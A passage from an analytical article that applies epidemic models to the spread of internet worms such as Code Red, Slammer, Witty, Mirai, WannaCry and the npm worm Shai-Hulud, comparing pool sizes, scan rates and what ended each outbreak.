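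Staniford and colleagues tested their model in a computer simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines and 10 scans a second. The formula gives a *K* of 2.5 per hour for that case, and the simulated outbreak fitted a *K* of 2.6.

The formula is harder to apply to the real worm. Six scans a second and a pool of 360,000 computers give a *K* of about 1.8 per hour, which is what Staniford estimated from the growth of the outbreak. But the telescope showed about 11 probes a second, which gives a *K* of 3.3. If both the 11 probes and the *K* of 1.8 were right, the pool would have been only about 195,000 computers, little more than half the number of addresses the telescope counted.

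One possible reason is that computers usually repeat a connection request that gets no answer, so 11 probes a second could represent far fewer different addresses. Zou and colleagues report that an infected computer had 99 connection attempts under way at a time and gave up on each after 21 seconds. If no address answered, that would come to about 4.7 new addresses a second and a *K* of 1.4. Quick replies would raise the rate, so six a second is plausible. Another possible reason is that infected computers differed widely in workload and connection speed, so 11 may not have been a good average.

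The uncertainty matters because the formula can also be used to calculate the size of a pool from an outbreak's early growth. If the measured scan rate is twice the real one, the estimated pool will be half its real size. *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005) presents a method for estimating a random-scanning worm's pool while the outbreak is still small. It recommends measuring scan rates where traffic leaves a network that contains infected computers, because a telescope catches only a small fraction of each computer's scans.

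The formula also means that patching some computers before an outbreak slows the worm's spread among the rest. If half the owners in a pool of 360,000 install the patch, the worm can infect only 180,000 computers, and each copy finds them at half the speed. A worm that would have infected half the vulnerable computers in six hours now takes nearly twelve, which gives the remaining owners more time to act.

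### The return on 1 August

Code Red's author programmed it to spread only between the 1st and the 19th of each month. Staniford and colleagues explain that computers with inaccurate clocks kept it spreading through late July, and on 1 August it began to spread widely again. This time it was not due to stop until the 19th.

By midnight Moore and colleagues had counted about 275,000 infected addresses. New infections peaked at 29,710 in the hour after 14:00 and stayed above 20,000 an hour until about 17:00. They then declined, which the researchers attributed to the worm approaching saturation.

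While this was happening, someone on a mailing list for network operators asked why the growth was tailing off. kc claffy, of the research centre that ran the telescope study, suggested that the worm was running out of hosts, as diseases do. In *Code Red growth stats*, claffy (2001) added that the worm probably wouldn't reach July's total because many people had installed the patch.

Staniford had made a forecast that morning from hourly scan counts posted by Dave Goldsmith of the satellite company Intelsat. The counts rose from 345 in the hour after midnight, US eastern time, to 13,085 in the hour after six. Staniford estimated a *K* of about 0.75 per hour and predicted that the worm would be as saturated as it was going to get by early afternoon in California. That evening, in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, he reported that it had "pretty much saturated". The forecast is better evidence for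 depletion than the July fit because he based it on data from before the growth slowed. But it is only one forecast, and he judged for himself whether it had come true.

He drew another conclusion from the lower *K*. If each copy of the worm scanned as fast as in July, a lower *K* meant a smaller pool, and he put it at roughly 45 per cent of July's. Staniford and colleagues later lowered the estimate to a little less than 40 per cent, using a *K* of 0.7, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable computers in the meantime. (Goldsmith's scan counts grew 38-fold in six hours, which is a rate of only 0.6 per hour and would make the pool smaller still.)

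The telescope counts don't agree. They show 275,000 addresses on 1 August, 77 per cent of July's 359,000. Every day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues also tested a random sample of 10,000 addresses infected in July. Of the servers that answered, only 32 per cent had the patch before the worm came back, which would leave 68 per cent still vulnerable.

The peak rate of new infections should rise with the square of the pool's size, because it is proportional to *K* times the size of the pool, and *K* is itself proportional to that size. August's peak of about 30,000 an hour was roughly a quarter of July's 2,000 a minute, or 120,000 an hour. That implies a pool about half as large in August, though the comparison is rough because July's figure is for the busiest minutes and August's is for a whole hour.

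| Evidence | August's pool as a share of July's |
|---|---|
| Early growth rate | 39–45% |
| Peak rate of new infections | about 50% |
| July's computers still without the patch | 68% |
| Addresses counted on the day | 77% |

The estimates based on speed are lower than the ones based on counts, perhaps partly because early growth depends on how many vulnerable computers are online at the time, while a day's count also includes those that people switch on later. Goldsmith's figures cover the American night, when many office computers would have been off. July's fastest growth came during the American morning, when people were switching them on.

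Filtering could also have slowed the worm without making the count much smaller. Some internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers. A block that stopped half of all scans would halve *K* even if nobody patched their computers. The 32 per cent figure may also understate how far the pool had shrunk, because it leaves out addresses that didn't answer. Moore and colleagues thought some of these addresses had filters or had turned off their web servers, so the worm couldn't reach them.

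claffy reported that the San Diego monitor was losing data that day, which would delay the first record of some computers and make the peak look lower than it was. None of these explanations is backed by a measurement large enough to account for the gap, so the August pool could have been anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent of July's.

August's count also suggests that the July outbreak had infected more than 60 per cent of the pool by the time it stopped. If the worm had infected between 300,000 and 359,000 computers by 19:00 on 19 July, and this was 60 per cent of the pool, the whole pool contained between 500,000 and 600,000. If owners had patched about a third of these by August, between 340,000 and 410,000 would have remained vulnerable. An August outbreak close to saturation should have infected most of them, but the telescope counted 275,000. This doesn't rule out the estimate by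 Zou and colleagues, because owners whose computers escaped in July may have patched faster than the rest.

### Reinfection, changing addresses and a rival worm

A computer that was rebooted but not patched became susceptible again immediately, as in the SIS model. It wouldn't have stayed uninfected for long, because 300,000 infected computers each making between 6 and 11 scans a second would try any given address every 20 to 40 minutes. The web server at Staniford's company logged more than 20 attempts on 19 July, about as many as this rate would produce in an evening of scanning. Many computers were reinfected while their owners were still installing the patch. Zou and colleagues point out that reinfection would not have inflated July's count, because a reinfected computer normally kept its address.

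Moore and colleagues concluded that counts of addresses are an unreliable guide to the number of infected computers over periods longer than 24 hours. Between 2 and 16 August, they recorded two million addresses spreading the worm, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers gave a customer's computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected computer could be counted many times. In many parts of the internet, the total number of infected addresses was up to fifteen times the number active at once.

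There was also an error in the opposite direction, because several computers in a home or office can share one public address, and a telescope counts them as one. Moore and colleagues tried to identify shared addresses by their unusually high scan rates, but the rates of single computers varied so much that this worked only in the most obvious cases. The 359,000 addresses of 19 July are therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of infected computers, but they leave out an unknown number that shared an address.

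On 4 August another worm, CodeRedII, began infecting computers through the same flaw. Despite its name, it was a separate program, and it mostly tried addresses close to the infected computer's own. The formula for *K* doesn't apply to such a worm, because the number of vulnerable computers at nearby addresses matters more than the number on the whole internet. Moore and colleagues saw no increase in the number of computers scanning their telescope after CodeRedII appeared, and had not expected one, because both worms infected the same population of vulnerable computers.

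The San Diego data could not distinguish the two worms because they recorded only attempts to connect, not what the worm sent afterwards. At the Berkeley laboratory, Staniford and colleagues could tell them apart by their requests. Over several months, they identified 139,000 addresses infected with Code Red, 125,000 with CodeRedII and 63,000 with Nimda, a worm that appeared in September. Only about 20,000 addresses had two of the three. Some of the overlap was probably hidden because computers changed addresses, but Staniford and colleagues also thought that competition from CodeRedII had held Code Red back for a while.

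Most owners who patched did so late. In the last week of July, they patched only about 1.5 per cent of July's infected computers a day, even though the news media were predicting the worm's return. The patched share doubled from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm came back. By 14 August owners had patched about 60 per cent of the infected computers in the United States and 66 per cent in the United Kingdom, but only 20 per cent in South Korea and 13 per cent in China.

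Enough vulnerable computers remained for Code Red to start spreading again at the beginning of each month. CodeRedII shut itself down on 1 October, as programmed. When Staniford and colleagues published their paper in 2002, each return of Code Red was stronger than the one before, and they did not know why.

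## Did the faster worms, Slammer and Witty, reach more computers?

Neither did. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, grew more than two hundred times as fast as Code Red and probably infected fewer computers. Witty, which appeared in March 2004, was slower than Slammer but much faster than Code Red, and infected about 12,000 computers, a thirtieth of Code Red's total. Both worms infected most of the computers vulnerable to them before anybody could respond, but the number of vulnerable computers was small.

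### Slammer's first ten minutes

Slammer exploited a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, but many owners had not installed it when the worm began to spread, just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes. After about three minutes, its copies together were making more than 55 million scans a second.

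Slammer spread quickly because each copy scanned quickly. A copy of Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies from the addresses it had tried. Slammer didn't need replies, so a copy could scan as fast as its network connection allowed. In the early minutes, a copy of Slammer averaged about 4,000 scans a second, compared with 6 to 11 for Code Red.

Slammer did not damage the computers it infected, but its traffic overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, and part of Bank of America's cash-machine network failed, as did the data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

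Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer in the first half hour. They treat this as a lower bound, partly because their monitors covered only 1/16,384 of all internet addresses. Slammer also had a flaw in how it picked addresses, so some copies never tried any address that the monitors covered. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) later gave a range of 75,000 to 100,000 computers for Slammer.

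The worm's early growth suggests a somewhat larger pool. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Sapphire was another name for Slammer), Moore, Paxson and colleagues made a preliminary estimate of *K* of 7 per minute, give or take 1. Using the formula that links *K* to scan rate and pool size, a *K* of 7 per minute and 4,000 scans a second imply a pool of about 125,000, with a range of 107,000 to 143,000 given the margin of error in *K*. The average scan rate is also approximate, so this is only a rough check. Even the top of the range is well under half of Code Red's 359,000.

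The figure of 90 per cent in ten minutes is also an estimate. The monitors detected each infection only after a delay, so Moore and colleagues used the scanning rate to work out what fraction of the vulnerable computers the worm would have infected.

### Bandwidth ran out first

Moore and colleagues compared Slammer's growth with the SI equation, using a *K* of 6.7 per minute. The curve fitted probes recorded by DShield, a project that gathers intrusion data from many networks, extremely well until the probe rate suddenly levelled off. Depletion slows growth gradually, because each infection removes only one host from the pool, so a sudden levelling-off needs another cause. Moore and colleagues attribute it to full network links and to networks that failed under the load.

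Most of the vulnerable computers were probably still uninfected when the worm began to run out of bandwidth. At the early rate of 4,000 scans a second each, about 14,000 copies would be enough to make 55 million scans a second, and 14,000 is less than a fifth of even the lowest estimate of the pool. At the same rate, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million scans a second.

Paxson explained the effect in a 2004 post to a mailing list for network operators. One infected machine could often fill the link that connected its site to the internet, so further infections behind the same link did not add to the worm's total scanning. If an office had ten vulnerable servers behind one such link, the first infected server would fill it, and the other nine would only share the same capacity.

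The worm continued to infect computers after its total scanning rate stopped growing, but the mathematics changed. In the SI model, a larger number of infected computers means more scans. Once the network is full, the total number of scans per second, *Q*, stays about the same however many copies there are. The susceptible share of the pool, *S*, then shrinks at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = −(*Q*/2³²) × *S*

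and the solution is exponential decay:

*S* = (share susceptible when the network filled up) × exp(−*Qt*/2³²)

With a *Q* of 55 million scans per second, the worm makes as many scans every 78 seconds as there are internet addresses. The number of uninfected computers in the pool falls to a tenth every three minutes. If 20 per cent of the pool was infected after three minutes, 92 per cent would be infected after six.

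The preliminary analysis makes a more cautious claim, that at this rate the worm would scan 90 per cent of the internet in a little more than ten minutes, but it doesn't show the calculation. The equation makes this claim believable, although it assumes that every scan reaches its target. Many scans can't have done so, because some networks had shut down or lost their connections.

With unlimited bandwidth and a *K* of 7 per minute, Slammer could have spread from one computer to 90 per cent of a pool of 75,000 in about two minutes. Congestion therefore delayed the worm by several minutes but protected few computers, because it didn't remove them from the pool and nobody used the extra time to patch them.

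*Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds congestion to the epidemic equations by limiting each worm copy's effective scan rate. The model accurately reproduces Slammer's total scan rate. This is good evidence for its treatment of bandwidth but weaker evidence about the number of vulnerable computers, because bandwidth limited the total scan rate.

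Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise and to block without disrupting much else. Moore and colleagues conclude that this filtering relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected computers, because the worm had infected almost all of them long before even the earliest filters were in place.

The scan rate is therefore a poor guide to how many susceptible hosts Slammer had left. It rose for about three minutes, levelled off because links were full, and later fell as sites installed filters. The pool of susceptible hosts was depleted a few minutes after the levelling-off, with no visible change in the scan rate.

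### The published doubling times

Moore and colleagues reported that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds for Slammer and every 37 minutes for Code Red. Neither doubling time is consistent with the *K* for the same worm.

Early in an outbreak, the number of infected computers grows in proportion to exp(*Kt*). It doubles when exp(*Kt*) is 2, which happens when *t* is ln 2/*K*, or 0.693/*K*. The published figures are instead very close to 1/*K*:

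| Worm | *K* | 1/*K* | Published doubling time | ln 2/*K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1.6 per hour | 37.5 minutes | 37 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Slammer | 7 per minute | 8.6 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

1/*K* is the average time an infected computer takes to find one new host. In that time, the number of infected computers grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, because new copies start scanning at once and find hosts of their own. If they waited until the end of the period to start, the number would only double.

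In one minute, a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds grows about 130-fold, while one with a *K* of 7 per minute grows about 1,100-fold.

The published doubling times for both worms most likely leave out the factor of ln 2. The preliminary analysis of Slammer calls 7 per minute "equivalent" to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, which suggests that the second figure was calculated from the first. The DShield comparison also used a *K* of 6.7, and the 1.6 for Code Red comes from the curve that Moore and colleagues compared with their counts in July 2001. The doubling time could still be right and *K* wrong. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a *K* of 4.9 per minute, which would lower the estimate of Slammer's pool from about 125,000 to 88,000, inside the range that Shannon and Moore gave.

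Slammer initially grew about 260 times as fast as Code Red by either measure, because the factor cancels out of the ratio. With the *K* of 1.8 that Staniford estimated for Code Red, the ratio is about 230. Moore and colleagues describe the difference more loosely as two orders of magnitude.

### Witty's small pool

Witty infected computers that ran firewall and security products from Internet Security Systems. The company and eEye, which had found the flaw, announced it on 18 March 2004, and the worm began to spread the next evening, US Pacific time. Earlier worms had appeared weeks or months after the flaws they exploited became public. Owners had only about a day to patch against Witty, so patching could have done little to reduce the number of vulnerable computers. Shannon and Moore put that number at about 12,000.

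Witty was active on 110 computers within ten seconds and on 160 within thirty, far too many for one copy to have found by random scanning, so it had a head start. Its spread then followed the usual S-shaped curve. The number of active infected computers levelled off after about 45 minutes, when Witty had infected most of the vulnerable computers.

The SI equation gives about the same time. Shannon and Moore report that infected computers averaged 970 scans a second at the peak of the outbreak. With a pool of 12,000, this makes *K* just under 10 per hour. An outbreak that starts from 160 infected computers then reaches 95 per cent of the pool in about 45 minutes, while one that starts from a single computer takes about 76 minutes. In this model, the head start saves about half an hour but does not change how many computers the worm can infect.

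The close match may be partly luck, because estimates of the scan rate vary widely. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) found that Witty's traffic had filled the San Diego telescope's network link about 13 minutes into the outbreak, and that the telescope missed about 30 per cent of the traffic sent to it. Their corrected figures imply that Witty sent about 4 million scans a second, whereas Shannon and Moore give more than 11 million. At the lower figure, *K* would be about 3.4 per hour at the worm's peak. Witty grew faster than that in its first quarter of an hour, so congestion probably slowed it down too as more copies competed for bandwidth.

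Kumar and colleagues also found that about 10 per cent of the vulnerable computers escaped because of a flaw in how Witty picked addresses, not because of burnout or chance. No copy of the worm ever tried about a tenth of the internet, so the vulnerable computers there were never part of its susceptible pool.

Of the 12,451 infected addresses that the telescope recorded in the first 75 minutes, 404 were addresses that the worm had not tried. The worm started on a few of the computers at these addresses. Others were probably security devices that monitored traffic to many addresses, or computers with more than one address. If all 404 were real infections of computers that the worm should have missed, the share that escaped was closer to 7 or 8 per cent.

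The same flaw caused Witty to try another tenth of all addresses twice as often as the rest, which created a natural experiment on the effect of more frequent contact. After 1,000 seconds, the worm had infected about a third of its 75-minute total among the ordinary addresses, and half of its 75-minute total among the addresses it tried twice as often.

Random contacts would produce roughly this result. If two-thirds of computers escape a given number of contacts, two-thirds of two-thirds, or 44 per cent, should escape twice that number, leaving 56 per cent infected. Later in the hour the order reversed, and new infections slowed more among the addresses that Witty tried twice as often, because most of the vulnerable computers there were already infected. Faster scanning infected the vulnerable computers sooner but didn't increase their number.

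### A worm that destroyed its hosts

Witty repeatedly overwrote random parts of an infected computer's hard disk until the computer crashed, often permanently. A crashed computer can't scan, so the worm was removing its own hosts. Half of the infected computers were inactive twelve hours after the worm began to spread.

This resembles removal in the SIR model. If half of Witty's hosts dropped out in twelve hours at a steady rate, γ was about 0.06 per hour and the average host stayed active for about 17 hours. Dividing the two estimates of *K* by γ gives an R0 between about 60 and 170. Under the final-size relation, practically every host would be infected at values that high. The number of infected computers would peak when only 1 or 2 per cent of the pool was still susceptible, so Witty stopped growing because it ran out of susceptible hosts, and it then declined because infected hosts dropped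 out.

The worm would have left a fifth of the pool uninfected if its R0 had been 2. At these values of *K*, computers would have had to drop out after 12 to 36 minutes on average. Computers that lasted for hours dropped out too late to protect the rest of the pool.

The destructive payload caused only part of the decline, because network operators also filtered the worm's traffic and owners cleaned their machines. A telescope can't distinguish a crashed computer from one behind a filter. Shannon and Moore believe the crashes were the main cause, because Witty's hosts disappeared much faster than those of earlier worms, but they don't estimate how much each cause contributed.

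The SIR equations assume a closed pool of hosts, but Witty's pool was also not quite closed. In a longer web version of their analysis, Shannon and Moore show that hundreds more vulnerable computers became active on Saturday morning, presumably when people switched them on. The same happened on Sunday and Monday, but fewer uninfected machines remained each day. With half of the worm's copies still running and sending about 2 million scans a second in total, a newly switched-on computer at a reachable address would have received its first scan after about 36 minutes on average. The daily fall in the supply of new hosts is some of the most direct evidence of depletion for any of the three worms.

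### Speed and small pools

The three worms compare as follows.

| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) | Witty (March 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | About 360,000 in the fitted curve, possibly 500,000 or more | At least 75,000, possibly about 125,000 | About 12,000 |
| Time to saturation | Slowing after about 9 hours; stopped at 14 | About 10 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Share of vulnerable computers reached | Disputed: 60 to 98 per cent by 19:00 UTC | Over 90 per cent | About 90 per cent |
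| What ended growth | Depletion and probably patching, then a programmed stop | Depletion, after bandwidth had slowed it | Depletion |

Code Red, the slowest worm, infected the most computers, followed by Slammer, the fastest, and then Witty. Three outbreaks are too few to establish a general rule, but the reason for this order is clear enough. More computers on the internet had the flaw that Code Red exploited than had Slammer's, and far more had Slammer's than had Witty's. Witty could infect only computers belonging to customers of one security company, however fast it spread.

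A worm's speed determined what share of the vulnerable computers it reached before people intervened. Owners had most of a day to respond to Code Red, and some used it to patch or disconnect their computers. They had no useful time to respond to Slammer or Witty. Staniford and colleagues had predicted in 2002 that a worm could infect most or all of its vulnerable targets in "a few minutes to perhaps an hour", and that the fastest kind might need only tens of seconds. Slammer confirmed the first prediction within months, and Witty's time was near the upper end of the same range, but neither worm came close to spreading in tens of seconds.

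Moore and colleagues also concluded from Slammer that speed makes small pools worth attacking. Until then, attackers had seen little use in a worm for software that ran on 20,000 computers or fewer, because a random scan was so unlikely to find one. By the formula for *K*, a worm with a pool of 20,000 and Code Red's rate of about six scans a second would have a *K* of 0.1 per hour. Starting from one computer, it would take about four days to infect half the pool and another four to infect nearly all of the rest. Owners would have had a week to notice the worm and install a patch, and each patched computer would have slowed it further.

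At Slammer's early rate of 4,000 scans a second, the same worm would have a *K* of about 1.1 per minute and infect half the pool in nine minutes. Moore and colleagues allowed a wide margin and said that a worm like Slammer could infect a pool of 20,000 in under an hour.

Witty confirmed this fourteen months after Slammer, in a pool of only 12,000 vulnerable computers. Its head start helped, but by the earlier estimate it would have needed only about half an hour more without one. Shannon and Moore called it the first worm to show that fast scanning could infect a small population very quickly. They concluded that computer owners could no longer rely on using uncommon software to keep them relatively safe.

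The small pool of vulnerable computers had protected owners of less popular software in two ways. It limited how many computers a worm could infect, and it slowed the worm down, which gave owners time to patch. Fast scanning took away only the time to patch. Witty could never have infected as many computers as Code Red, but it was very likely to infect any computer that had the flaw and an address within its reach.

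## What has ended later software worms?

People have stopped most later worms, so Code Red and Slammer are poor guides to how worms usually end. A researcher halted WannaCry in 2017 by registering a web domain, and in 2025 the owner of a software registry removed the packages that were spreading Shai-Hulud. Mirai, which infected cameras and home routers in 2016, may have run short of hosts for a time, but patching and action by network operators probably caused its later decline.

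### Mirai levelled off before it peaked

Mirai infected internet-connected devices, mostly security cameras, video recorders and home routers, by trying common factory passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. One such attack, on 21 October 2016, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

For *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked the worm for seven months with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. It began to spread on 1 August 2016. A single computer had scanned the internet for two hours beforehand, and 834 devices were scanning within the first minute, so the worm probably started from a list of devices already found. It had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after twenty hours. The number of infected devices initially doubled about every 75 minutes, but growth must have slowed,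 because at that rate it would have gone from 11,000 to 64,500 in a little over three hours.

Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that weak hardware, password guessing or a bottleneck in the operators' own servers may have slowed Mirai. Copies of Mirai only found vulnerable devices, and a separate server infected them. If that server was the bottleneck, more copies would not have made Mirai spread faster, much as extra copies of Slammer did little to speed its spread once its traffic had filled the network.

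The number of devices infected with Mirai levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017. These figures count the devices scanning at the start of each hour. Over the seven months, Mirai's scans came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, mainly because devices kept changing address, as Code Red's hosts had.

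The September plateau looks like the balance between new infections and recoveries in the SIS model. Restarting a device cleared Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the worm could infect the device again.

The share of vulnerable devices left uninfected at that balance depends on how often devices restart. If each device restarts once a day on average, Mirai's average growth rate between the tenth minute and the twentieth hour implies an R0 of about 3, which would leave a third of the vulnerable devices uninfected. Under the same assumption, its faster initial growth implies an R0 of about 14, which would leave only 7 per cent uninfected. With weekly restarts, even the slower growth would leave only about 6 per cent uninfected. Cameras and routers can run for weeks without a restart, so restarts alone probably kept only a small share of the vulnerable devices free of infection. However,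 we can't tell how close Mirai came to infecting them all without a count of the vulnerable devices.

Versions of Mirai also competed with each other for the same devices. Mirai's source code became public on 30 September 2016, and dozens of variants followed. Once on a device, Mirai removed competing programs and closed the openings through which they could return. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The original botnet (a network of infected devices under one operator's control) was the largest in late September and early October, but two newer ones overtook it in mid-October.

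This competition kept the number of devices infected by each version well below the number that were vulnerable. It reduced the total much less, because a device stayed infected when one version took it from another. The telescope counted all the versions together, so only unrelated malware could have held devices missing from its count.

The November peak came from a new group of hosts. On 26 November a variant started to infect home routers through a flaw in their remote-management system, and the total at least doubled. The September plateau had therefore reflected a limited supply of devices with guessable passwords, and Mirai's operators could still infect other devices. Many Deutsche Telekom customers had the flawed routers, and the company patched them soon afterwards. Infections did not drop immediately, perhaps because the patch took effect only after a restart, but by 10 December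 the European networks that had suddenly appeared among the most infected were no longer there.

Depletion can't explain why infections then fell to 100,000, because running out of new hosts doesn't remove the worm from those already infected. The fall was very uneven across networks. Between September and February, Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5 per cent of its infected devices, the Vietnamese company VNPT lost 90 per cent and Claro lost 80 per cent. These three networks accounted for about 30 per cent of the worldwide reduction. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that certain operators had acted against the worm.

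### WannaCry and the stop domain

WannaCry, which encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom, began to spread on 12 May 2017. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web domain and continued only if it got no answer. A researcher known as MalwareTech found the domain in the program and registered it for $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*. From then on, copies that could reach the domain stopped trying to infect other computers.

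On 16 May the security company Rapid7 (2017) reported that the surge in scanning of 12 to 14 May had started to tail off, although its survey of the internet still found many vulnerable devices. Such a survey also misses computers behind firewalls, which a worm can reach from an infected machine inside the same network.

A modified version of WannaCry with a different stop domain was also finding computers to run on. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered that domain on 15 May and received about one connection a second. Some of these computers may already have had the original version, but all were still open to infection three days after the outbreak began. Another worm, NotPetya, exploited the same Windows flaw the following month.

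The share of susceptible computers that WannaCry had infected is harder to estimate. *WannaCry* (2017), by Kryptos Logic, which ran the stop domain, calls the widely reported figure of 200,000 affected systems a conservative estimate. In the title, the company also claims 16 million averted ransoms in two weeks, but that total probably counts many computers more than once.

In December 2018 WannaCry was still running on many machines. Kryptos Logic's Jamie Hankins reported that 220,648 addresses had contacted the domain in 24 hours. TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* gives his weekly count as more than 630,000. The weekly count is probably so much higher because computers changed address or were off on some days. Even the daily count is higher than the 200,000 systems first reported.

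Those computers were still infected, and their copies of the worm could have started spreading again if the domain had gone offline. WannaCry's end therefore depended on somebody keeping the domain running, which isn't necessary when an outbreak ends for lack of susceptible hosts.

### What counts as a host for Shai-Hulud

npm is a public registry, owned by GitHub, from which programmers download packages of ready-made JavaScript code. Shai-Hulud, a worm named after the sandworms in *Dune*, spread through it in two steps. An infected package ran the worm on the computers of people who installed it. If the worm found credentials for publishing to npm there, it used them to publish infected versions of the packages that the account controlled, and these infected the next group of computers.

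A computer without publishing credentials cannot spread the worm further through npm, although the worm can still steal data from it. An account with credentials can spread the worm to hundreds of packages at once. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that one account released 639 infected versions within an hour during a wave in May 2026. TrustedSec's *Shai-Hulud Is Back, and This Time It Ate the Whole Ecosystem* counts more than 300 packages in that wave. If accounts rather than packages are counted as hosts, this large outbreak may have had only one host.

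The number of packages is also a poor guide to how many computers were exposed. According to Datadog's figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm infected 796 packages in November 2025, with more than 20 million combined downloads a week. A successor called ChainDrop infected over 400 packages in August 2026, but their combined installs were about 23 times November's rate, according to Muncaster (2026) in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*.

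### The registry's removals

GitHub learned of the first wave on 14 September 2025. By the end of the first day of reports, researchers had found 338 infected versions of 164 packages, according to JFrog's *Shai-Hulud npm supply chain attack*. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), which Decipher (2025) dates to 22 September, states that the company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that carried known signs of the worm.

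GitHub credits itself and the packages' maintainers with preventing "an endless stream of attacks". It has an interest in that conclusion, but the worm's return supports it. Two months later a new version infected several hundred packages, so the first version had not stopped for lack of hosts.

The attacker uploaded the second wave's infected packages between 21 and 23 November, according to The Hacker News (2025). The worm copied stolen data into public repositories (online project folders) on GitHub, which let researchers follow its spread. *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports more than 25,000 such repositories on the first day. New infections fell sharply after npm and its partners removed the infected packages.

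About 100 to 200 new repositories kept appearing every day for the next month. Over 90 per cent of these late infections came from one infected add-on for code editors. The add-on's registry had withdrawn it on 26 November, but computers that already had it kept it because there was no newer version to replace it. The developers released a clean update on 24 December after Wiz prompted them, and five days later only a handful of new repositories were appearing each day. About another 5 per cent of the late infections came from companies' private copies of the registry and from packages stored on their own computers.

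Such a steady trickle could continue without a steady supply of new hosts, because one computer could produce several repositories. Wiz counted more than 29,000 repositories but only a little over 12,000 different machines. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) found that only 23 per cent of infections were on developers' own computers. Most of the rest were on automated build systems, which often install packages afresh for every job, so one system can pick up the same infected package repeatedly until somebody removes or blocks it.

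The same analysis gives the best evidence that the second wave had not depleted its supply of susceptible hosts. Over 60 per cent of the npm credentials the worm had exposed still worked on 1 December, a week after new infections fell sharply. The worm had lost access to most of its computers, but many of the accounts that could have spread it were still usable. By 28 December, more than 90 per cent of the credentials no longer worked.

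Removals were so effective partly because spread was concentrated. Two packages accounted for over 60 per cent of infections in November, so removing them would have prevented more than half of that month's infections, at least in the short run. Code Red could not be stopped this way because every infected computer scanned for new targets itself, and nobody could switch them all off from one place.

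### How quickly a package has to come down

On 8 October 2026 researchers found the worm in a package from Tensorlake, a company whose platform runs AI agents. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that people downloaded the package about 12,000 times a week and that researchers detected the infection about 11 minutes after its release.

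At that rate, about 13 people would download the package in 11 minutes. Suppose one download in 50 reaches a computer whose credentials let the worm infect one more package of similar popularity. Thirteen downloads would then lead to an average of 0.26 newly infected packages, and the outbreak would die out. If the package had stayed up for a whole day, 1,700 downloads would have led to about 34 newly infected packages. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but whatever the true figure is, the effective reproduction number is proportional to how long the package stays available.

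For popular packages, 11 minutes may be too long. ChainDrop's packages together had about 46,000 installs a minute, or half a million in 11 minutes. Many of those installs would have been of older, clean versions, but if even one in a hundred was of an infected version, 5,000 computers would have been exposed. It is less clear how ChainDrop's growth ended than how the 2025 waves ended, and even its size is uncertain. Microsoft counted more than 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* attributes the figure in its title to researchers at the security company Aikido.

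### New accounts or old ones?

Stolen credentials link some of the waves. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) judges that the September outbreak followed directly from an August attack on Nx, a set of programming tools. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that an attacker can hold back some stolen credentials and use them to start a new campaign weeks or months later. Aikido notes that the second wave came just before npm's deadline for revoking old credentials, when many developers had yet to adopt a safer way of publishing.

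But that wave first got in through a weakness in a project's automated build process, according to Wiz, so it may not have needed any of September's credentials. Its best-known victims included Zapier, PostHog and Postman. Another wave started in TanStack's packages on 11 May 2026 and spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch (Akamai, 2026). ChainDrop's packages belonged to many unrelated publishers, and Microsoft's evidence suggests that it got in through stolen maintainer credentials.

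Old credentials therefore seem to have started some of the waves, while most of the spread was probably through new accounts. But a list of prominent victims is weak evidence for this, and settling it would require comparing all the affected accounts.

An account can be compromised again in a later wave even after its owner revokes the stolen credentials, because the new ones are just as useful to a worm that finds them. To shrink the pool of susceptible accounts, GitHub limited some credentials to seven days and promoted "trusted publishing", which doesn't need a long-lived credential. The wave of 11 May 2026 then got in through this kind of automated publishing. As with Mirai's routers, the attackers had found another group of hosts after defenders protected part of the old one.

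The worm's source code appeared publicly the day after that wave began, as Mirai's had in 2016. Removing the infected packages in May ended the 639-version outbreak, but it did not make the registry immune to the same program. The program reappeared in four packages in September 2026, after 111 days.

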